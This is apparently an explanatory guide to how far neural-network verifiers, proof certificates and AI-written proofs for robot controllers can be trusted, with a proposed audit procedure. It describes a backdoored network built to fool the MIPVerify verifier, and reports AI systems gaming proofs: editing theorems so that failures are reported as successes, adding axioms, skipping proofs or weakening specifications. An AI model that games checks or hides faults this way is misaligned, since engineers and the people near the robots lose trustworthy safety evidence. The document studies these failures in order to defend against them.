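In those attacks on MIPVerify, the network might have met the specification in exact arithmetic. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks that plainly violated it.

One unit in each network calculates a sum of the form ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge number. The network adds the 1 last, so the 1 is kept and can change the answer. MIPVerify leaves the order of addition to its solver, which loses the 1 and treats the unit's output as zero. MIPVerify reported "holds" for all 8,500 networks tested (500 variants for each of 17 values of ω) with each of three solvers.

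Anyone who inspected the weights would notice a number like 2⁵⁴, so the team replaced it with a product of smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2. MIPVerify still gave wrong answers for these networks with all three solvers, in 92% to 99% of cases at the smallest ω and in every case at larger ω.

Zombori and colleagues also describe how to attach the trick to a normal digit classifier as a backdoor. The combined network passes verification just as the original does, but a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner can trigger whatever behaviour the attacker wants. A robot maker who buys a trained controller from a supplier faces the same risk. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but the maker would have to install the changed network, because the new verification result applies only to that one. The team expects that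 other attacks are possible.

### Counterexamples planted on purpose

Bugs are harder to find than rounding errors, because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest problems. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, entered VNN-COMP 2023, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers. It reported "holds" for every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network, and no competitor found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver.

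Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by creating problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks on random data. For up to ten inputs per network, they chose a point near the edge of the permitted range and trained the network to give a wrong answer there by a very small margin, while training it to answer correctly everywhere else a standard search looked. They then ran much stronger searches and dropped every planted counterexample those searches found, which left 206. They also added problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume "holds" was always wrong.

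The table shows where the tested verifiers reported "holds" despite a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can each split a problem into cases in two ways, and the two ways gave different results.

| Verifier | Networks affected | False "holds" on these networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2 with average pooling | 10 of 10, or 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT | the same 2 | 10 of 10, or 4 of 10 |
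| Marabou, 2023 version | 1 with tanh units | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 2 vision transformers | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none | 0 |
| PyRAT | none | 0 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no wrong answers, but neither could handle the vision transformers, so their results cover fewer networks. On the other 21 networks, no verifier wrongly reported that a property held, though most tools failed to find most of the counterexamples.

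α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The library assumed that each patch starts where the previous one ends. When that was false, it calculated wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with part of an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

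α,β-CROWN is also the verifier behind the Lyapunov proofs described earlier. The pooling bug does not affect the Lyapunov benchmark in VNN-COMP, whose network has no pooling layers. But a user could only know this by comparing the bug with the network, and while the bug was undiscovered, nobody could have made that comparison.

### What the competition can penalise

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gave tools 10 points for a correct result and nothing for "unknown", and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Guessing "holds" therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the main track. The table shows seven tools.

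| Tool | "Holds" scored as correct | Counterexamples scored as correct | Results penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column counts both false "holds" results and missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer blames the tool's penalties on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one set of problems about classifying sentences.

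The set with planted counterexamples exposed wrong answers again in 2026. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that set had a counterexample, so a "holds" result probably meant a bug. The 2026 set also seems to include true specifications, since five tools each scored 14 correct "holds" results on it. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the 2026 set and α,β-CROWN received one. Without that penalty, α,β-CROWN would have placed first on the set, which its own team had proposed the year before.

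For most other problems, the organisers don't know the right answer. They count "holds" as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the middle columns can include false results. For example, 204 "holds" results from SobolBox counted as correct, although its developer calls them unsound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones, and reports "holds" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation.

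The 2023 pattern also recurred. On 200 problems about vision transformers, the tool ACT reported "holds" for all 200, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123 and no other tool for more than 111. No tool found a counterexample. ACT may be better at these problems, but we can't tell from the score.

Even a counterexample can be ambiguous when it lies very close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a specification while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly in the permitted range. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that reported "holds".

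Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, running mostly on Opus 4.8. It finished second overall in the competition without a penalty, which is good evidence that it is rarely wrong on similar problems. The result provides little evidence about layer types or settings that the competition doesn't include, which is where α,β-CROWN's pooling bug occurred.

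### Safer rounding and second opinions

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three digits, it would store 1/3 as between 0.333 and 0.334, which keeps the true value within the bounds. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this respect on ordinary processors. The competition's best tools depend on graphics cards for their speed, so requiring this protection can slow verification.

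The bounds must also cover rounding that occurs when the robot runs the network. Jia and Rinard point out that a faster routine or a chip that computes with fewer digits can invalidate a result that was sound for the original software. They suggest that developers state which implementations their results cover. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this, because the robot would have to run the network in exact arithmetic too, and they knew of no deep-learning library that supports it. A more practical option is to restrict weights and intermediate values to a coarse grid, so that the software can round away any small error, but researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

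Running a second verifier can expose bugs and rounding errors, and it sometimes takes little time. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, finding that the specification held in 139 and was violated in 47. According to the published times, all three tools finished in under six seconds on many of these problems.

There are fewer tools to choose from for learned controllers with Lyapunov functions. The competition had 80 such problems. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 specifications, and no other tool proved any. The two tools also use some of the same techniques, and as the auto_LiRPA case showed, checking a result with a second tool helps little if both tools share the faulty part.

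### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also write down its reasoning in a form that a much simpler program can check. Such a record is called a proof certificate, and Marabou can produce one. The small network from the Reluplex example shows how this works. Its output y equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. Suppose the specification is that y stays below 1.01 for all x between −1 and 1. A violation would need y to be at least 1.01. The certificate rules this out in two cases:

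- If x is zero or more, the network requires y − x = 0. But y is at least 1.01 and x is at most 1, so y − x is at least 0.01.
- If x is zero or less, the network requires y + x = 0. But y is at least 1.01 and x is at least −1, so y + x is at least 0.01.

A larger network has many equations per case, so the certificate lists a multiplier for each one. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds them up, and confirms that no values within the variables' limits satisfy the resulting equation. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) explains that a version of the Farkas lemma guarantees suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints contradict each other. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou found the multipliers, so a bug in Marabou's search would lead to a certificate that fails the check.

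The user has to trust the checker instead. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also make rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a theorem prover, which lets the developers prove the checker correct.

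Certificates can be very large. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), their size depends heavily on how many times the verifier splits a problem into cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. Katz and colleagues often needed to split on about 10% of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network. If every branch of a proof split on 30 units, there would be 2³⁰, or about a billion, final cases. Storing 300 8-byte multipliers for each case would take about 2.6 terabytes. Checking every case against the network's roughly 13,000 weights would take about 14 trillion multiplications, or roughly four hours at a billion per second. The number of cases is a pessimistic estimate because many branches end after fewer splits, but exact arithmetic would also be much slower than this rate.

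A specification may still hold when a certificate fails its check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), which added certificates to Marabou, found that some certificates were incorrect, probably because of rounding, even though the results were correct. A user who gets an incorrect certificate has to run the verifier again or confirm the result another way.

Certificates also don't yet cover the networks on which Marabou failed Zhou and colleagues' test. Those networks use tanh, which is a smooth curve, and certificates support only functions made of straight pieces, such as the ReLU. Most other verifiers return no certificate, although the organisers of VNN-COMP hope to require one eventually.

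### What a checked certificate leaves trusted

A certificate proves that a set of equations has no solution, but someone still has to check that the equations describe the right network and specification. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, and in the 2022 version the certificate did not cover this step. Errors can also enter when a tool reads the specification. Until 2026, VNN-COMP's file format had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version of the format has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

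Evidence from outside robotics suggests that these connecting parts deserve the most suspicion. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. It found none in the verified protocols, which were the part the proofs covered.

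A robot's connecting code unpacks sensor messages, converts units, loads the weights and sends commands to the motors. Suppose a certificate shows that the braking robot's network always brakes when its input is below 0.4, which the engineers meant as metres. If the lidar software delivers centimetres, an obstacle 0.3 m away arrives as 30, and the robot keeps driving.

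## Specifications and proofs written by an AI system

A proof checker rejects false steps, but it doesn't check whether the definitions match what the engineers meant. A certificate for the braking network passes whether they meant 0.4 metres or 0.4 centimetres. AdaCore's engineers addressed this by writing their rover's safety formula themselves. If one AI system writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can misread the requirement and repeat the mistake in all three. The three would then be consistent with each other but not with the requirement.

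Much of this work uses the proof assistants Lean or Rocq. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel checks AI-written proofs in the same way, so a person needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it relies on.

### Four proofs for a robot that crashes

Take the braking robot with the 0.4 m trigger. At speed v, it travels up to 0.2v metres before the brakes take effect and v²/4 metres while braking, so the distance left when it stops is

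r(v) = 0.4 − 0.2v − v²/4.

The specification should require r(v) to be above zero for every speed from 0 to 1 m/s. r(v) doesn't meet this requirement, because r(1) is −0.05. An AI system that has to deliver a "verified" controller could still produce any of the following, and a proof assistant would accept it.

| Fault | What the AI system proves | Why the proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that can never occur | For every whole number v above 0 and below 1, r(v) is above zero | There is no such number |
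| A conclusion that is always true | In whole centimetres, the distance left is never negative | Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 40 − 45 = 0 |
| A weakened requirement | For every speed up to 0.9 m/s, r(v) is above zero | The statement is true, but the robot drives at 1 m/s |
| An added axiom or a skipped proof | The right specification | An axiom asserts that the brakes always suffice, or the placeholder "sorry" stands in for the proof |

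*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a real example of an impossible condition. Researchers gave Kimina, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the false claim became provable. The researchers found silent corrections of this kind in every specialised translation model they tested, most often in the models best at translating true statements.

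Added axioms and skipped proofs are the easiest faults to find. Lean warns when a proof is skipped with "sorry" and can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and ordinary proofs need at most three standard ones. An AI system can also tamper with the theorem itself. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 often edited text it was supposed to leave unchanged, for example by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failed attempts to be reported as successes. The researchers responded with a program that restores the original text, but this doesn't work when an AI system writes its own specification, because there is no original to restore.

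### Checking whether a proof is vacuous

Hardware engineers had trouble with empty, or vacuous, proofs long before language models existed. In 1997, Beer and colleagues described how model checkers can detect them automatically. After a formula passes, the tool replaces one part of it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks it again. If the harder formula also passes, the replaced part made no difference and the original result is vacuous.

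A vacuity check on the Scout Mini's guard, G(too_close → F stopped), replaces parts of the formula and runs the model checker again. Replacing "F stopped" with "false" gives G(too_close → false), which means the robot is never too close to anything. If the model checker confirms this, the original formula holds whether or not the robot ever stops. Replacing "too_close" with "true" gives G(F stopped), which holds for a robot that never moves. If the original formula is not vacuous, the tool can return a witness, such as a run in which an obstacle comes too close and the robot then stops. An engineer can then judge whether that run shows the intended behavior.

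A user of a proof assistant can do the same by finding values that satisfy all of a theorem's conditions. The search fails at once for the whole-number speeds above. The program verifier Dafny can similarly warn when a proof relies on contradictory assumptions, and SPARK's prover can warn when a precondition is always false.

Detecting the always-true conclusion takes a different replacement. If the engineer swaps the 40 cm trigger for any other number and the theorem still holds, the trigger played no part in it. FORGE's audit, which looked for contracts and invariants that were just "true", would have missed this fault. No vacuity check catches the 0.9 m/s limit, because such speeds exist and the conclusion does depend on them. A person has to know how fast the robot drives to notice that fault.

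### A benchmark with 80 faulty specifications

CLEVER is a set of 161 short programming exercises for testing AI systems in Lean. The system reads an English description and writes a specification. It then has to prove that this specification is equivalent to a human-written reference specification, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed the whole sequence for one of the exercises, with ten minutes of computing time.

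In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, first published in May 2026, Sosso and colleagues gave the same exercises to three newer AI agents. The agents could see Lean's error messages and keep trying for an hour per task, or four hours for Kimi.

| Exercises out of 161 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification arguably valid in at least one run | 159 | 150 | 140 |
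| Specification proved equivalent to the reference in at least one run | 67 | 60 | 46 |
| Program proved to meet the reference (one run) | 104 | 105 | 77 |

The 98.8% that Sosso and colleagues report for Claude represents 159 valid specifications. This figure is generous because it counts the best of up to three runs and because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid. In one of the runs, Claude could submit four candidates for an exercise. A single run with a plain prompt produced 147 valid specifications. The researchers did inspect Claude's arguments and found them reliable.

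Most of the gap between 159 and 67 came from the benchmark. The study found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. In 15 references, the human writer had written "P and Q" where the exercise meant "if P, then Q". The same mistake would turn the robot's requirement "if an obstacle is near, the robot brakes" into "an obstacle is near and the robot brakes", which no controller could satisfy on a clear road. Another 12 references grouped their terms wrongly, and 21 misread the description.

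For 13 more exercises, the reference was sound but the English allowed another reading. The requirement "Brake when an obstacle is within 0.4 m" is similarly ambiguous at exactly 0.4 m. A specification that requires braking there and one that allows driving are both defensible but not equivalent, so CLEVER would give the second no credit if its reference were the first. Asking Claude for every admissible reading hardly helped. Of the 290 candidates it wrote for 105 exercises, only 15 matched a reference.

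Equivalence can also be vacuous. CLEVER's theorem requires that a program meet one specification if and only if it meets the other. This is true of any two specifications that no program can meet, however different they are, and Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that satisfies each of them.

Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 exercises in which the reference specification or a definition it used was faulty. It succeeded in 13 of the 17 cases where the fault seemed to make the specification weaker, and in 21 of the other 64. This result is the most relevant to robots because a weaker specification is easier to meet, so the faults that loosen a safety requirement are the ones a prover is least likely to expose. Comparing two separately written specifications exposed many more of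 the faults than trying to prove programs correct did.

The old score of 1 in 161 is out of date. Claude completed 59 exercises by the same criterion, and the faulty references lower that number. When the agents instead had to meet specifications they wrote themselves, Claude produced a valid specification and a proved program for 151 of the 157 exercises whose fixed parts had no defects. However, these exercises are textbook functions a few lines long, with no sensors, timing or physics.

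### Translating a requirement into temporal logic

Robot requirements usually concern the order and timing of events, so engineers often write them in temporal logic. An AI system asked to formalize "when an obstacle is near, the robot must stop and stay stopped until the way is clear" might return any of these formulas, where U means "until" and requires its second part to become true eventually.

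| Formula | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| (F near) → (F stopped) | A robot that stands still before setting off has already satisfied it and never needs to stop again |
| G(near ∧ stopped) | It demands an obstacle at every moment, the same mistake as in 15 of CLEVER's references |
| G(near → F stopped) | The robot may stop after the collision and may drive on immediately |
| G(near → (stopped U clear)) | The robot must already be standing still when the obstacle comes near, and the way must clear at some point |

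The last formula looks closest to the English, but no robot with a braking distance can satisfy it in general. Even a robot that stops instantly violates it if it then waits forever in front of a wall. An AI system that has to produce a proof would need to loosen the formula. It might allow the 0.7 s that the braking robot can need to stop from 1 m/s, including the delay before the brakes take effect, or it might set no time limit by using "eventually". With the 0.7 s limit, the robot stops short of the obstacle if "near" begins more than 0.45 m away, but with "eventually" it may stop only after hitting the obstacle. NASA's FRET tool reduces such errors by giving each of its structured English phrases a fixed translation, but the engineer still has to choose the right phrase.

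Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, which tests how well language models specify real software in TLA+, a specification language built on temporal logic. The leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformity with the code. In one case, researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A one-sentence robot requirement is a much smaller task, so these scores shouldn't be used to estimate error rates for robot specifications. A model could still make the same kind of mistake, since a standard formula for "avoid obstacles" is easy to find and may not fit the robot in question.

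In mathematics, too, a tool can accept a formula that misstates the original statement. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided part of this problem by taking their specifications from existing tests. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

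All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, and a fuzzer runs it on huge numbers of generated strings to look for failures. Claude turned the tests into mathematical specifications that cover all inputs below a size limit, not only those a fuzzer tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such entry points and inputs under 64 MB. For each entry point, they show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so testing could never cover them all.

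Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the full proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 750,000 lines per entry point. By comparison, the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark in the field, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Nobody could review 180 million lines by hand, but Rocq checked them. People need to review the 239 specifications and the mathematical description of the processor and operating system instead.

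RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports second-hand the limits that Anthropic states. The proofs cover single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. Anthropic also stresses that verified software can still contain errors, because each guarantee applies only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

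Proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler being correct, which is an advantage over FORGE, whose provers check models extracted from the source. But most computers don't use RISC-V processors, so the proofs don't directly apply to the compiled libraries their users run. "No crash" is also a modest property. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the output. For a robot, the same kind of proof would show that the control program doesn't crash, but it wouldn't rule out the robot driving into a wall.

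Still, failed proofs exposed faults that fuzzers had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's examples include a counter error that could cause out-of-bounds writes during decompression, a vulnerability in the widely used XML parser libexpat, and an image-decoder bug that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the fixed code.

All of this comes from the developer, and the press reports repeat it without an outside check of the specifications. Comment from others has been general. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about AI-written software proofs, Metz notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. He also quotes Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex and runs a start-up that builds formal-methods tools, as saying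 that these methods can do for software what they have done for open problems in mathematics.

### Whether specification is now the hard part

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has a commercial interest in presenting the work that still needs experts as the valuable part. Their argument is worth checking against evidence from people who don't share that interest.

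Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. In one method, the model argued informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. It found eight of the bugs this way when it had to work out for itself which rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. However, they supplied the rule that the bug was known to break, which gave the model a hint about where to look. An engineer with a new controller can't give such a precise hint.

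Half of the human-written reference specifications in CLEVER were faulty, while Claude wrote an arguably valid specification for nearly every exercise. So specification may be the hard part, but humans may not be better at it than AI systems, at least for short functions with a clear description. AI systems do much worse on larger systems like Etcd, and having a second AI system review the specifications is an imperfect safeguard. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Rust programs in which AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faults.

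They also point out that an AI-written model of a program may not match the program. The model can leave out an error path, and the proofs about it will still succeed. They prefer a translator that follows fixed rules, because correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. Another option, which takes less work, is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. For a controller, this would reveal a missing branch for lost sensor readings only if some of the generated inputs contained lost readings.

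Anthropic acknowledges this gap in FlashProve, its system for proving which language model produced a given reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the protocol is described in a paper, defined in Lean and implemented in code, and that the team doesn't promise that all three agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

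### What AI assistance makes affordable

The case for having an AI system write proofs starts with the labor they require. The proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification took about 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C. Few robot makers could put that much work into a controller, which is one reason formal methods are so rare in robot control code. If an AI system can write most of the proof, an engineer can spend the time on the specification instead.

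Writing a specification also exposes bugs before anyone has proved anything. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean and sometimes TLA+. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing conflicts. They call this good news but add that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a similar experience among blockchain developers. Ordinary review, in one case by Claude, had missed several bugs that became apparent once the team wrote precise specifications and tried to prove them.

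A bug found this way is real even if the specification is flawed, because an engineer can confirm it by running the code. The robot's failed proof at 1 m/s is similarly useful because it gives the engineer a speed and distance to test and a reason to move the trigger.

AI assistance is easier to trust when people have already settled the specification. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a return to SPARK code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the newest version of the prover could no longer complete the proof, and repairing it by hand would have taken several days. He gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem is AdaCore's chief product officer and has an interest in the outcome, but he plausibly explains that the code already contained its specifications and much of the reasoning behind them. The agent only had to help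 the prover verify properties that already held, and comparing the specifications with the old ones would show whether it had changed any.

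## How to scope a verification claim and audit it

Ochem had old specifications to compare with the new ones. Someone who reads that a robot has "all safety requirements satisfied" has no such baseline and needs to ask for evidence, one requirement at a time. Four labels are enough to sort it:

- **Proved:** a tool established the specification for every case in the stated conditions.
- **Tested:** the controller passed runs that check the requirement.
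- **Argued:** someone gave reasons, such as a code review, but no proof or test.
- **Not covered:** there is no evidence.

The table applies these labels to FORGE's governor for the underwater vehicle.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a deadlock state | Proved for the extracted model | FDR4 and Isabelle results |
| Enter normal operation only within the speed and distance limits | Argued | Claude's trace names the code responsible |
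| Advise 0.1 m/s on entering high caution | Argued | Claude's trace names the code responsible |
| Keep the vehicle clear of obstacles | Not covered | The model leaves out the vehicle's motion |

The last row describes the governor's purpose, so it belongs in the table even if the requirements list omits it. No row is marked "tested" because Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who developed FORGE, report no runs of the Java code with sensor readings. A few tests at the limits would strengthen the evidence for the second row. The governor must prevent entry into normal operation when a static obstacle is at 299 mm, and allow it at 301 mm when every other condition is met.

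"Safety requirements" is also a poor name for the whole list. Wei and colleagues sort the 51 requirements into 12 types, including data types, constants and variables. Code can satisfy a requirement about a data type and still steer the vehicle into a collision.

The evidence supports this claim:

> FORGE translated version [identifier] of the governor's Java code into formal models. FDR4 found no deadlock or divergence when variables were limited to the listed ranges. Isabelle proved that the model cannot deadlock and that its transitions preserve the generated invariants. Dafny proved that each transition meets a contract generated from the same code. These results apply to the Java code if the translation is faithful, which nobody has proved. They do not show that the code's speed and distance limits match the requirements, or that the vehicle avoids obstacles.

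A headline has room for less, but "governor model proved free of deadlock, obstacle limits not verified" is short and still true.

### The audit in eight steps

A carefully worded claim can still be false. The table lists the checks in a practical order, because a mismatch in the first one makes the rest pointless.

| Step | Ask for | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the artefact | Fingerprints of the verified file and the file on the robot | They differ |
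| 2. Read the specifications | Each specification beside its requirement | A specification allows something its requirement forbids |
| 3. List the assumptions | Measurements that support each one | An assumption is false where the robot works |
| 4. Break the controller | Everything needed to rerun the proof | The proof succeeds for a controller that violates the specification |
| 5. Get a second opinion | A certificate, or a run of another tool | A counterexample also occurs on the real controller |
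| 6. Establish authorship | Who or what wrote the code, specification, tests and proof | Nobody independent of the code checked the specification |
| 7. Trace the model to the machine | Every translation step, with evidence | A step changes the controller's commands |
| 8. Set an expiry rule | A list of changes that require a new check | Such a change has happened without one |

A failure voids the claim as worded, though a narrower claim may survive.

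For the first step, engineers can use a hash function, which turns a file into a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. Hashing matters more for AI-written code because the same requirements can lead to many different programs. FORGE's main experiment produced five governors in five runs, and a proof about one doesn't cover the other four.

For the second step, it helps to ask the person responsible for a requirement to describe, without looking at the code, one run it allows and one it forbids. The formula for the Scout Mini's guard fails this check because it allows the robot to hit the obstacle before stopping, and a vacuous specification also fails.

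### How far each assumption can slip

The braking robot with a 0.5 m trigger stops 0.05 m short of the obstacle in the worst case. An auditor can work out how much error in each assumption would use up this margin.

| Assumption | Value in the proof | Contact occurs at | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | about 1.07 m/s | Speed logs, including slopes |
| Delay before braking | 0.2 s | 0.25 s | Timing under full computer load |
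| Braking power | 2 m/s² | about 1.67 m/s² | Brake tests on every floor |
| Distance reading | exact | 5 cm too long | Sensor tests with dark and shiny objects |

These limits apply to one error at a time. At 1.05 m/s with a delay of 0.22 s, both values are within their limits, but the robot needs 0.507 m to stop and hits the obstacle. The auditor should ask for the worst combination of errors that the measurements allow. If that combination exceeds the margin, the claim about the robot fails, even though the proof is still correct.

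### Breaking the controller on purpose

A proof that still succeeds after someone has made the controller unsafe doesn't establish safety. To test the braking robot's proof, the auditor changes the trigger from 0.5 m to 0.4 m and keeps everything else the same, including the specification that the distance stays above zero.

The auditor should work out the expected result before running the tool. The robot can need 0.45 m to stop, so a deductive proof has to show that the trigger distance exceeds this. That is true of 0.5 and false of 0.4, so the proof must fail. A tool that produces counterexamples should return a run like this one:

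1. The robot starts 0.5 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s.
2. After 0.1 s, it is 0.4 m away and the code commands "brake".
3. After 0.3 s, it is 0.2 m away and the brakes take effect.
4. After about 0.58 s, it hits the obstacle at about 0.45 m/s.

If the proof succeeds anyway, there are several possible causes:

- The tool checked only that the code commands "brake" below its own trigger distance, so the specification changed along with the code.
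- The plant model reacts faster than the claim states. With a delay of 0.1 s, the robot needs only 0.35 m and a 0.4 m trigger is enough.
- The assumptions contradict each other, which leaves no runs to check.
- The tool read an old file or reused a stored result.

A failed proof can also mislead, for example if the edit contained a typo or the tool ran out of time. The auditor should therefore confirm that the failure concerns the stopping distance and include some edits that leave the robot safe.

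| Change | Distance needed to stop | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger becomes 0.4 m | 0.45 m | fails |
| Trigger becomes 0.46 m | 0.45 m | holds |
| Trigger becomes 0.6 m | 0.45 m | holds |
| Brake command deleted | robot never stops | fails |
| Braking power in the model becomes 1 m/s² | 0.70 m | fails |

A reachability tool might return "unknown" for a 0.46 m trigger, but that wouldn't invalidate the claim. The 0.6 m trigger is safer and should pass. This differs from mutation testing because the stopping distance determines which changes are faults.

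The same step shows what FORGE's proofs cover. Dafny would still accept the governor's code if the auditor changed the 300 mm limit to 30 mm, so the proof does not cover this limit. If the auditor instead deletes every transition out of high caution, FDR4 or Isabelle should reject the result. FORGE's correction loop has to be off during this test, or Claude may repair the planted fault.

For a learned controller, the auditor can replace the network's output with zero. In the small example with the limited push, the deviation then grows by 20% per step, so the verifier must reject the Lyapunov function |x|.

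### Second opinions and authorship

A second tool should share as little code as possible with the first. If it times out or returns "unknown", the claim's status doesn't change. Rerunning FORGE's own regression test doesn't count as an independent check.

The record of authorship should name the person, script or specific AI model version that produced each item. For the governor, it would list Claude for the Java code and the requirement trace, and scripts that worked from that code for the contracts. Wei and colleagues wrote the structured requirements themselves, because the published descriptions were loose prose or models in older notations.

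The auditor should also ask whether an AI agent could edit the specification or assumptions while trying to make the proof succeed. If so, someone needs to compare the final text with the version that people approved.

### From the model to the motors

The seventh step is to check every conversion the controller goes through between the proof and the motors. A learned controller often trains on a powerful computer and then runs on a smaller chip, perhaps with less precise numbers. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to document any transformation between the two environments and demonstrate that it doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. A simple test is to feed the same recorded inputs to both versions and compare their commands. If any command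 differs, the claim is void until someone shows that the difference is harmless.

Some of the translation tools may need qualification, which means evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its intended use. Aviation's DO-178C distinguishes tools that could insert an error into the product, such as code generators, from tools that could only fail to detect one. Its companion, DO-330 (2011), sets out what developers must show at each of five qualification levels. The requirements are stricter for tools that could insert errors and for more critical software.

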